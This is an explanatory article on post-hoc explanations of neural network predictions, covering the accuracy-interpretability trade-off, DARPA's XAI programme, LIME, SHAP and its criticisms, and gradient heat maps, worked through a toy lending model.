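# Post-hoc explanation of neural network predictions and the accuracy-interpretability trade-off

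## Two ways to make a prediction understandable

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. Developers often use such explanations with neural networks, which predict well on many tasks but work in ways people cannot follow. The alternative is to build an interpretable model, which reaches its predictions in a way people can follow. Lenders and hospitals face this choice when a prediction can lead to a refused loan or a biopsy. Much of the argument over the choice concerns the accuracy-interpretability trade-off, the claim that interpretable models predict less well than models people cannot follow.

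### What a neural network computes

A machine learning model takes inputs and returns an output. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the usual names, "feature" for each input and "prediction" for the output. For a lender, the features might be facts about an applicant's debts and payment record, and the prediction might be an estimated risk of default. For a medical scan, the features are typically the brightness values of thousands of pixels.

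An invented lender with only two features is enough to show the parts. Let D be 1 if an applicant has high debt and 0 if not, and let L be 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment and 0 if not. The lender's model is

default risk = 0.1 + 0.1D + 0.1L + 0.2DL

and the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.30 or more. The last term multiplies D by L, so it adds something only when both are 1.

| High debt (D) | Recent late payment (L) | Default risk | Decision |
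|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | refuse |

The same model can be written as a small neural network. A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One popular function, ReLU, turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged. The lender needs three neurons between its features and its output. The first outputs D, the second outputs L, and the third outputs ReLU(D + L − 1), which is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 0.1, plus 0.1 times each of the first two neurons' outputs, plus 0.2 times the third's. This network has thirteen weights and constants, four of them zero, and gives exactly the risks in the table.

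A person chose those thirteen numbers, but in a real network a training procedure sets the weights. The procedure runs the network on a batch of examples whose answers are known, measures how far the predictions are from those answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Engineers choose the examples, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but nobody writes a rule about debt or late payments. Training adjusts billions of weights this way in the largest AI systems, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

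### Why the weights do not give the reasons

A neural network's prediction is hard to understand partly because it can involve millions of multiplications. Anyone with the network's file can read its weights, and each step of the arithmetic is simple, but Molnar (2025) writes in *Methods Overview* that a person has no chance of following the whole path from input to output.

Even someone with the patience to read every number would rarely find one that stands for a recognisable reason. In the toy lender, the last neuron means that the applicant has both problems at once. But in a large network, the logic of a decision is spread across millions or billions of numbers, with no readable match between a number and a concept, according to *Explainable AI*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE. OpenAI says that most neurons seem to have many different functions.

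Some researchers try to work out the mechanism anyway, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The OpenAI team trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In such a model, the team could isolate the handful of components that determine whether quoted text in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. This fully explains one very simple behaviour, but large parts of the computation remained unexplained even in these models, which were far smaller than the leading systems.

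A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because somebody keeps it secret. Either cause is enough. The toy lender's model uses only simple arithmetic, but it would be a black box to every applicant if the lender kept the formula secret. When the formula is visible, a reader can check any explanation of the lender's decisions against how the model actually works, which is seldom possible with a real network.

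### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

By the mid-2010s, researchers were using the word "interpretability" for several different things, often without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated two broad ideas. Transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns the looser question of what else people can learn from it.

Transparency comes in three forms:

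- **Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The toy lender passes easily.
- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of questions) covers all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
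- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which gives each feature one weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution. For deep networks there was no comparable guarantee that training would work on a new problem.

A model can have one of these and lack another, so a simple-looking model isn't always transparent. Nobody can simulate a linear model with many thousands of features, and a compact neural network may be easier to understand than a very deep decision tree. Individual weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models also often need heavily processed features to approach a network's performance, and those features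 may mean little to people. Some businesses still choose transparent models. The credit-scoring company FICO named interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear method for estimating probabilities, on features that include debt ratio and the number of late payments.

Post-hoc explanation requires none of the three. It can explain a prediction without revealing the mechanism behind it and "without sacrificing predictive performance", in Lipton's phrase, because the explanation is produced after training and cannot change the network's predictions. One such method finds the earlier cases that the network represents most similarly and presents them as grounds for the prediction. For example, a doctor learns that a tumour was classified as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours. This comparison is useful to the doctor, although it doesn't show how the network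 computed the prediction. Doctors themselves cite case studies in support of a treatment.

Lipton compared post-hoc explanation to the way people explain their decisions. A loan officer can say why she turned somebody down, but nobody can trace the decision through her brain. The processes people use to decide and to explain may be separate. People have none of the three forms of transparency, so their decisions are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, if at all. But people also give plausible reasons that are not their real ones, and Lipton warned that post-hoc methods could likewise produce plausible but misleading explanations.

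The usual scores for a model depend only on its predictions and the correct answers. Lipton reasoned that if people still want an explanation, they must care about something those scores leave out. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to pick productive staff, but also to be ethical and lawful, and nobody knows how to express ethics and lawfulness in a formula. Because different people will want different things from an explanation, Lipton set a demanding but sensible standard for researchers who propose a post-hoc method, asking them to name a definite purpose and show evidence that the method serves it.

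The two approaches are less distinct in practice. Molnar notes that even logistic regression, a standard example of an interpretable model, needs some processing after training before people can interpret its weights in terms of probabilities.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The belief that making models more understandable makes them less accurate shaped the best-known research effort in the field. On 10 August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. According to the call, early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps as the basis for an explanation. They were also expensive to build and failed on real-world problems. Machine learning models worked much better, but people could not read their internal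 representations.

DARPA presented the trade-off as a fact, describing "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Often the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were the least accurate. Three years later, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha softened the wording slightly, writing that there "seems to be" such a tension.

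A graph carried the idea further than the text of the call did. Gunning (2016) showed it to prospective bidders the day after the call came out, in the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It plots prediction accuracy against explainability for families of models, from neural networks to decision trees. The explainability axis is labelled "notional", and the models' positions reflect DARPA's view of the situation, not measurements. Turek's 2021 DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still included the graph, which was marked "notional" and "circa 2016". It is disputed whether measured accuracies support it.

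DARPA wanted to keep accuracy high while improving explainability, and it described three strategies for doing so.

Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that it learns features people can recognise. It also includes training a second network to generate explanations, much as existing networks generated captions for images.

The strategy called interpretable models replaces the network with a more structured model, such as a list of if-then rules learned from data. DARPA thought such models worth funding "even if their performance is less than optimal".

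Model induction treats any finished model as a black box and uses experiments on it to infer a simple model that people can understand. This model, called a surrogate, is fitted to approximate the black box's outputs.

In Lipton's terms, interpretable models are designed for transparency, and model induction is purely post-hoc. Deep explanation includes both approaches. A network with recognisable features gains some decomposability, but a second network that writes captions for the first network's decisions reveals nothing about how the first one works.

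Work ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation because the explanations were not meant for engineers. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) described the user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning, and the call gave the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to look more closely at a computer's recommendation. For the same reason, Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could measure how good an explanation was. They planned to compare users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, along with users of an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

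### Access and scope

Post-hoc methods differ in how much access they need to the model. Some only change the input, run the model again and record how the prediction changes. For example, a user can cover part of a microscope image and see how the predicted chance of cancer changes. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that this works on a commercial product whose maker won't give access to the model's internals, though some versions need thousands of runs for a single slide.

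Other methods also use the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if a given feature increased by a tiny amount. Computing gradients efficiently means working backwards through the network's layers, so these methods require access to the weights as well as the outputs. An outside auditor who can only submit test applications to a lender cannot use them.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one case, such as a single applicant or scan, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many cases. One global method shuffles the values of a feature, such as debt status, among all the applicants in a set of records and measures how much the model's errors increase. A large increase means that the model as a whole relies on debt status, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

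Access and scope vary independently, so a method that only queries the model can be local or global. Innani and colleagues found that most methods in the computer analysis of tissue images are post-hoc, use the model's internals and explain one case at a time. The toy lender's refused applicant, with a risk of 0.50, also needs a local explanation. If the lender keeps its formula secret, that explanation will have to come from queries alone.

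## Scoring each input from outside the model: LIME and SHAP

An applicant who cannot see a lender's formula can still learn about it by submitting altered applications and noting how the estimated risk changes. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known post-hoc methods, automate this process. Both give each feature an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the original model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when each feature becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could be revealed.

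### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is "model-agnostic" because it works on any model whose outputs a user can obtain. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) based LIME on the idea that a simple model can often imitate a complicated one near a single case, even when no simple model can imitate it everywhere.

LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the superpixels in a photograph, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It then makes altered copies of the case by deleting words or greying out superpixels at random. It runs the black box on every copy, records the output, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts. The slopes of that linear model are the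 attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Loss(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- x is the case to explain, and f is the black box.
- g is a candidate surrogate, here a linear model.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of an altered copy z. Ribeiro and colleagues used exp(−distance² / σ²), where the distance runs from x to z and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
- Loss is the sum, over all copies, of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))². The list z′ has a 1 for each part of the copy that is on and a 0 for each part that is off.
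- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more, so K limits the length of the explanation.

LIME picks the K parts with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most slopes to zero, because finding the best K exactly would take too long. It then fits the remaining slopes by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a model that combines decision trees, here 1,000) took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

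The toy lender's refused applicant has D = 1 and L = 1, and switching a feature off means setting it to 0. Only four copies are possible, including the unaltered one. Suppose that LIME queries each of them once, that each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by 0.25, and that K is 2. The best surrogate is then

surrogate risk = −0.028 + 0.26D + 0.26L

| High debt (D) | Recent late payment (L) | Weight | Lender's risk | Surrogate's risk |
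|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.232 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | −0.028 |

LIME attributes 0.26 to the debt and 0.26 to the late payment. The surrogate is nearly exact for the applicant, but it gives a person with neither problem an impossible risk below zero. The lender adds 0.20 only when both problems occur together. A linear formula has no term for that, so the fit spreads the extra amount over the two slopes and leaves the largest error where the weight is smallest.

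The slopes also depend on the weighting. Each slope would be 0.20 if all four copies counted equally, and close to 0.30 if the altered copies had almost no weight. The lender's formula doesn't determine which figure is right, because someone must first choose how close to the applicant a copy must be to count. The explanation also depends on the limit K. With K = 1, the surrogate can use only one of the two features, and both fit equally well, so the explanation would name either the debt or the late payment, although the lender refused the applicant for having both.

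LIME cannot explain some models, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of one that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No list of superpixels can explain its predictions, because the tone is in every patch. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and showing users the result.

### Random sampling and unstable explanations

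A photograph with 50 superpixels has about a quadrillion possible copies, and LIME typically queries the model on a few thousand of them, chosen at random. Two runs on the same photograph use different copies, so they can return different attributions.

The toy lender shows how this happens when a sample is too small. Suppose one run draws the original applicant, the copy with only the debt and the copy with neither problem. A linear surrogate in two features has three parameters, so it fits these three results exactly, whatever their weights. It attributes 0.10 to the debt and 0.30 to the late payment. If another run draws the copy with only the late payment instead of the copy with only the debt, the surrogate attributes 0.30 to the debt and 0.10 to the late payment. The explanation's main reason for the refusal changes from the late payment to the debt, even though the applicant and the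 model are the same in both runs.

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies have little weight. A larger sample also helps but requires more queries. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable by drawing the same sample each time, but it doesn't make that sample more representative.

### The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME partly to catch models that give correct answers for bad reasons. One of their classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism by group, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME attributed one of the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On a separate set of web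 pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, while guessing would get 50%.

The team deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people could detect such a fault. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did, and the classifier learned to recognise snow. Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

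| Students (of 27) | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might use | 12 | 25 |

Nearly all the students found the fault, so LIME can help people notice this kind of problem. It is less clear how much of the change was due to LIME, because no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. A fault in a medical scan might also be harder to recognise in a highlighted patch than snow is. And because the students saw no explanations of a classifier that worked properly, the experiment cannot show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious.

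### SHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's attributions for the refused applicant add up to 0.52, although the applicant's risk is only 0.40 higher than that of a person with neither problem. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, avoids this mismatch. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then set three requirements for those numbers:

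- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the attributions add up exactly to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

Only one set of numbers meets all three. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced these numbers in 1953 for a problem in game theory, how to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed different amounts. With features as the players and the prediction as the winnings, the attribution of feature i is

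φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i (including the empty set), and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the amount i adds to the output when S is already known. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible feature orders that begin with the members of S, followed immediately by i. The Shapley value is therefore the amount a feature adds to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could become known one at a time.

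For the toy lender, the baseline, or reference input that supplies values for unknown features, is a person with D = L = 0. The risk starts at 0.10 and must reach 0.50.

| Order | Debt adds | Late payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Late payment first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each feature gets 0.20, and the two scores add up to 0.50 − 0.10. The first two rows contain the same figures as the two unlucky LIME runs, but SHAP averages them instead of returning whichever one the sample happened to produce.

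Game theorists usually derive the formula from a slightly different list of axioms. Two players who always add the same amount must get equal shares. A player who never adds anything must get nothing. If the winnings are the sum of the winnings from two games, each player's share must be the sum of that player's shares in the two games. The second axiom applies to v, not to the model itself, so whether SHAP gives zero to a feature the model ignores depends on how v handles unknown features.

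### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the features. The toy lender's features have four subsets, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm stays fast on every problem as the number of features grows.

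KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression much like LIME's. It switches sets of features off, queries the model and fits a linear surrogate, but it replaces LIME's distance-based weights with

weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features still on and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly in both cases. With four features, a copy has a weight of 0.25 if one or three features are on, and 0.125 if two are on. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the slopes of the surrogate are the Shapley values. The proof assumes that the regression includes every subset. With many features KernelSHAP has to use a sample, so its attributions can also vary from run to run.

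On the toy lender, KernelSHAP's surrogate is 0.10 + 0.20D + 0.20L. Unlike LIME's surrogate, it matches the lender's model exactly for both the applicant and a person with neither problem. For a person with just one problem, it gives a risk of 0.30 instead of the lender's 0.20.

TreeSHAP is faster but works only on decision trees and models that combine many trees. It uses information stored in the tree during training, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. When the tree splits on a known feature, TreeSHAP follows the branch that fits the case. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. This requires access to the trees but no random sampling. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which approximates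 the attributions by working backwards through the layers, so it also needs access to the model's internals.

### What happens to absent features

A model needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose what to substitute for an unknown feature. The toy calculation used the baseline value, 0, whereas Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction for cases that match the applicant on the features in S. When features are correlated, the choice between these approaches can change the explanation completely.

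Suppose that debt and late payments always occur together among the lender's customers, and that half of the customers have both. A second lender serves the same people with a simpler model, which ignores late payments:

default risk = 0.1 + 0.4D

The two models agree on every customer. Both give a risk of 0.50 to people with both problems and 0.10 to people with neither.

Conditional SHAP, the version that follows Lundberg and Lee's definition, starts from the average risk of 0.30. Learning about the debt raises this to 0.50, because every customer with high debt also has a late payment. Learning about the late payment afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, the late payment adds 0.20 and the debt adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 0.10 in both models, even though one of them ignores the late payment.

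The baseline version does distinguish the models, giving 0.20 and 0.20 for the first and 0.40 and 0 for the second. But it requires each model's risk estimate for a person with high debt and no late payments, and no such customer exists.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but Kumar and colleagues point out that in practice KernelSHAP draws the unknown features from the data independently of the known ones. This makes it an interventional method, like the baseline version, because it sets features to new values without accounting for how they normally occur together.

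| Source of the absent values | Starting risk | First model (D, L) | Second model (D, L) | Queries impossible customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baseline person with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0 | Yes |
| All customers, ignoring the correlation | 0.30 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20, 0 | Yes |
| Customers who match on the known features | 0.30 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | No |

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that SHAP guarantees zero for an unused feature only in its interventional form. TreeSHAP is a partial exception. It is meant to estimate the conditional average, but a tree for the second model would split only once, on debt, so TreeSHAP would give late payments zero.

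A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs an interventional method, while someone looking for hidden discrimination may prefer a conditional one. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender treats people differently according to their neighbourhood and so, indirectly, their race. A conditional method can give race some credit even if the model never receives it as an input. Some researchers consider this a strength, while others find it paradoxical that an unused feature gets any credit.

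### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues argued that both choices cause problems. Interventional methods run the model on combinations of feature values that were absent from its training data. For example, if a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, changing the third alone produces an impossible case. The model's output for that case reveals little about how it treats real ones, but still affects the attributions. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations hide the discrimination.

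*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar warning about correlated features. It adds that querying a model outside the data can be correct if the goal is to learn how the model would react to unusual inputs.

Conditional methods avoid impossible cases, but they require an estimate of how every group of features relates to the rest. Their results also depend on which features the analyst counts. In the second lender's model, debt gets 0.20 if it is the only feature counted and 0.10 if late payments are counted too, although the model is the same. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature that always matches a harmless-looking one. Two fairness audits of the same model will report different figures for the sensitive feature if only one audit counts the harmless-looking feature.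 Near-copies are also a problem, since *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that the exact SHAP attributions for two features do not always become equal as one feature approaches a copy of the other.

One proposed fix uses knowledge of causes. If debt causes late payments, the calculation can consider only the orders in which debt comes first, which would give debt the full 0.20 and late payments nothing. The result then depends on how much the analyst already knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

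Even when features are independent, SHAP is much less informative for models in which features interact than for models that add up separate effects. For a linear model, the attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by its difference from the average, as most people would expect. But if a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, values of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and SHAP attributes 0.5 to each feature. It gives the same attributions when both values are 1. SHAP also splits the toy lender's extra 0.20 for having both problems equally between the two features, and the result doesn't show that they interacted.

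The attributions can also mislead somebody who wants a different decision. Paying off the debt would reduce the refused applicant's risk by 0.30, to 0.20, and the lender would approve the loan. But the applicant might read SHAP's 0.20 for debt as the size of the reduction and expect a risk of 0.30, which is still a refusal. SHAP's figure is an average of several differences, and the effect of changing debt alone is only one of them. SHAP in its usual form also explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, which can be an odd comparison. In the population where the two problems always occur together, nobody has the average risk of 0.30.

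Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. An analyst can choose and state a specific baseline, so that the attributions explain a definite difference, such as why this applicant's risk is 0.50 when a person with neither problem has a risk of 0.10. Any method that gives each feature a single number must also divide joint effects somehow, and an equal division at least favours neither feature. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar reports that in his experience different methods, including SHAP, usually gave a coherent picture of a model even though theory suggests they could go wrong. He calls this evidence anecdotal. Even with these replies, a SHAP value does not predict what would happen if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues advised against SHAP except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

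### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, made a more basic criticism, which applies even if the features are independent and the calculation is exact. They found that Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and substantial for one that is irrelevant. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough.

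*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes an example small enough to check by hand. It has two features, here called A and B, and the case to explain is A = B = 1.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so A is relevant and B is irrelevant. If all four combinations of A and B are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning A first raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. Learning B first raises it to 1.25, and learning A next lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The two changes for A cancel out, so SHAP gives A a score of 0 and the irrelevant feature B a score of 0.25.

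In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) measured how common such results are by examining every possible yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. That makes 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each. In the table below, the second column shows the share of functions with the problem on at least one input, and the third shows the share of all function-input pairs where it occurs, calculated from the paper's counts.

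| Problem | Functions | Function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest score | 1.90% | 0.2% |

Small non-zero scores for irrelevant features are therefore normal, but the most serious error is rare. These figures are also a poor guide to models in use, since most of the 65,534 functions follow no pattern that anyone would train a model to learn. But the problem extends beyond yes-or-no functions, as Létoffé and colleagues constructed examples with continuous inputs and smoothly changing outputs that give equally misleading scores.

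One possible reply is that relevance and attribution measure different things. In the example, B affects the output when A is 0, so it affects the average that SHAP starts from. SHAP correctly explains why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75, while a sufficient set correctly identifies what guarantees an output of 1.

This reply explains the numbers, but it doesn't justify the common reading of them as a ranking of the reasons for a prediction. That reading isn't only the users' mistake, since Marques-Silva and Huang quote early advocates of the method who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0. Létoffé and colleagues quote other defenders, who credit SHAP with contributing to discoveries in science, engineering and business, and who note that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and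 colleagues rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, although a record of useful results is better evidence than a citation count.

### Corrected scores

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called explaining predictions with Shapley values "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argued more narrowly in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the fault lies only in the choice of v, and that Shapley's way of sharing out credit can stay. Their preferred correction sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 if they are not. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

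In the example with A and B, the corrected scores are 1 for A and 0 for B. For the first toy lender's refusal, debt and the late payment get 0.5 each, because the lender refuses only people who have both. For the second lender, debt gets 1 and the late payment gets 0. However, the corrected scores always add up to 1, so they no longer show how much each feature raised the risk. An applicant far above the lender's limit can get the same scores as one barely above it.

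Létoffé and colleagues (2026) describe nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. They compared its rankings with those of the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets, scoring agreement on the top five features, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average score ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They concluded that the two programs were essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the others. The comparison shows that the choice of v matters in practice. It can't show which ranking is better for users, because nuSHAP is correct by definition if relevance is the standard. On the digit images, nuSHAP was also faster, taking 49 seconds compared with 281 for SHAP.

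Other papers propose different ways to divide credit among the features. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that gives every subset of features equal weight. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), from research on database queries, suggests further measures derived from the Shapley value.

Correlated features are still a problem for the corrected scores. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, one must consider every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. nuSHAP can't do this for complex models, so it checks only a sample of cases, which may be the training data. Suppose the sample is the second lender's records, in which everyone with a late payment also has high debt and was refused. In these records, a late payment appears sufficient for refusal.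 Debt and the late payment would get 0.5 each, so the late payment would again get half the credit even though the model ignores it.

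## Heat maps for image networks

Unlike a feature in a loan application, the brightness of one pixel in a photograph means almost nothing by itself. Explanations of image networks are therefore usually heat maps, which overlay the image and mark the regions that a method scores as important to the prediction.

Scoring each pixel by querying the model also takes many runs, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a Shapley calculation would need 10,000 runs of the network for just one of the possible orders of those features. LIME needs fewer runs because it switches whole superpixels on and off, but its explanation is then no finer than the superpixels. Gradient methods need much less computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.

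### The plain gradient

The simplest heat map gives each pixel the score

Eᵢ(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

- x is the image, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i.
- S(x) is the network's score for one class, such as "dog".
- ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ is the gradient, or how fast the score changes as pixel i alone gets brighter.

If D and L in the toy lender example can take any value from 0 to 1, the gradient is 0.1 + 0.2L for debt and 0.1 + 0.2D for late payments. The refused applicant has D = L = 1, so each feature scores 0.30. The two scores add up to 0.60, while SHAP's added up to 0.40, because gradients are rates of change at the applicant's own values and SHAP's scores are shares of the risk.

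A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, a network that assigns a probability near 1 to "dog" may have almost no gradient at the pixels that raised the probability.

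The plain gradient often gives a noisy map, and researchers have proposed several variants to improve on it. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp, attractive outlines.

### Integrated gradients

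Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The method starts from a baseline image, usually a black one, and blends it gradually into the real image, collecting gradients along the way. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

- x is the real image and x′ is the baseline.
- F is the network's output for the class.
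- α runs from 0 to 1, so x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline when α is 0 and the real image when α is 1.
- The integral is the average gradient of pixel i over all the blends.

Software approximates the integral by averaging over a finite number of blends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends were usually enough to get within 5% of its value.

For the toy lender, the baseline is D = L = 0, and every blend between it and the applicant has D = L = α. The gradient for each feature is 0.1 + 0.2α, which averages 0.20, and each feature changes by 1, so each scores 0.20. The lender's three-neuron network gives the same scores, although its gradient jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 halfway along instead of rising steadily. The scores add up to the 0.40 difference in risk, as SHAP's local accuracy also requires. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for practically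 any neural network.

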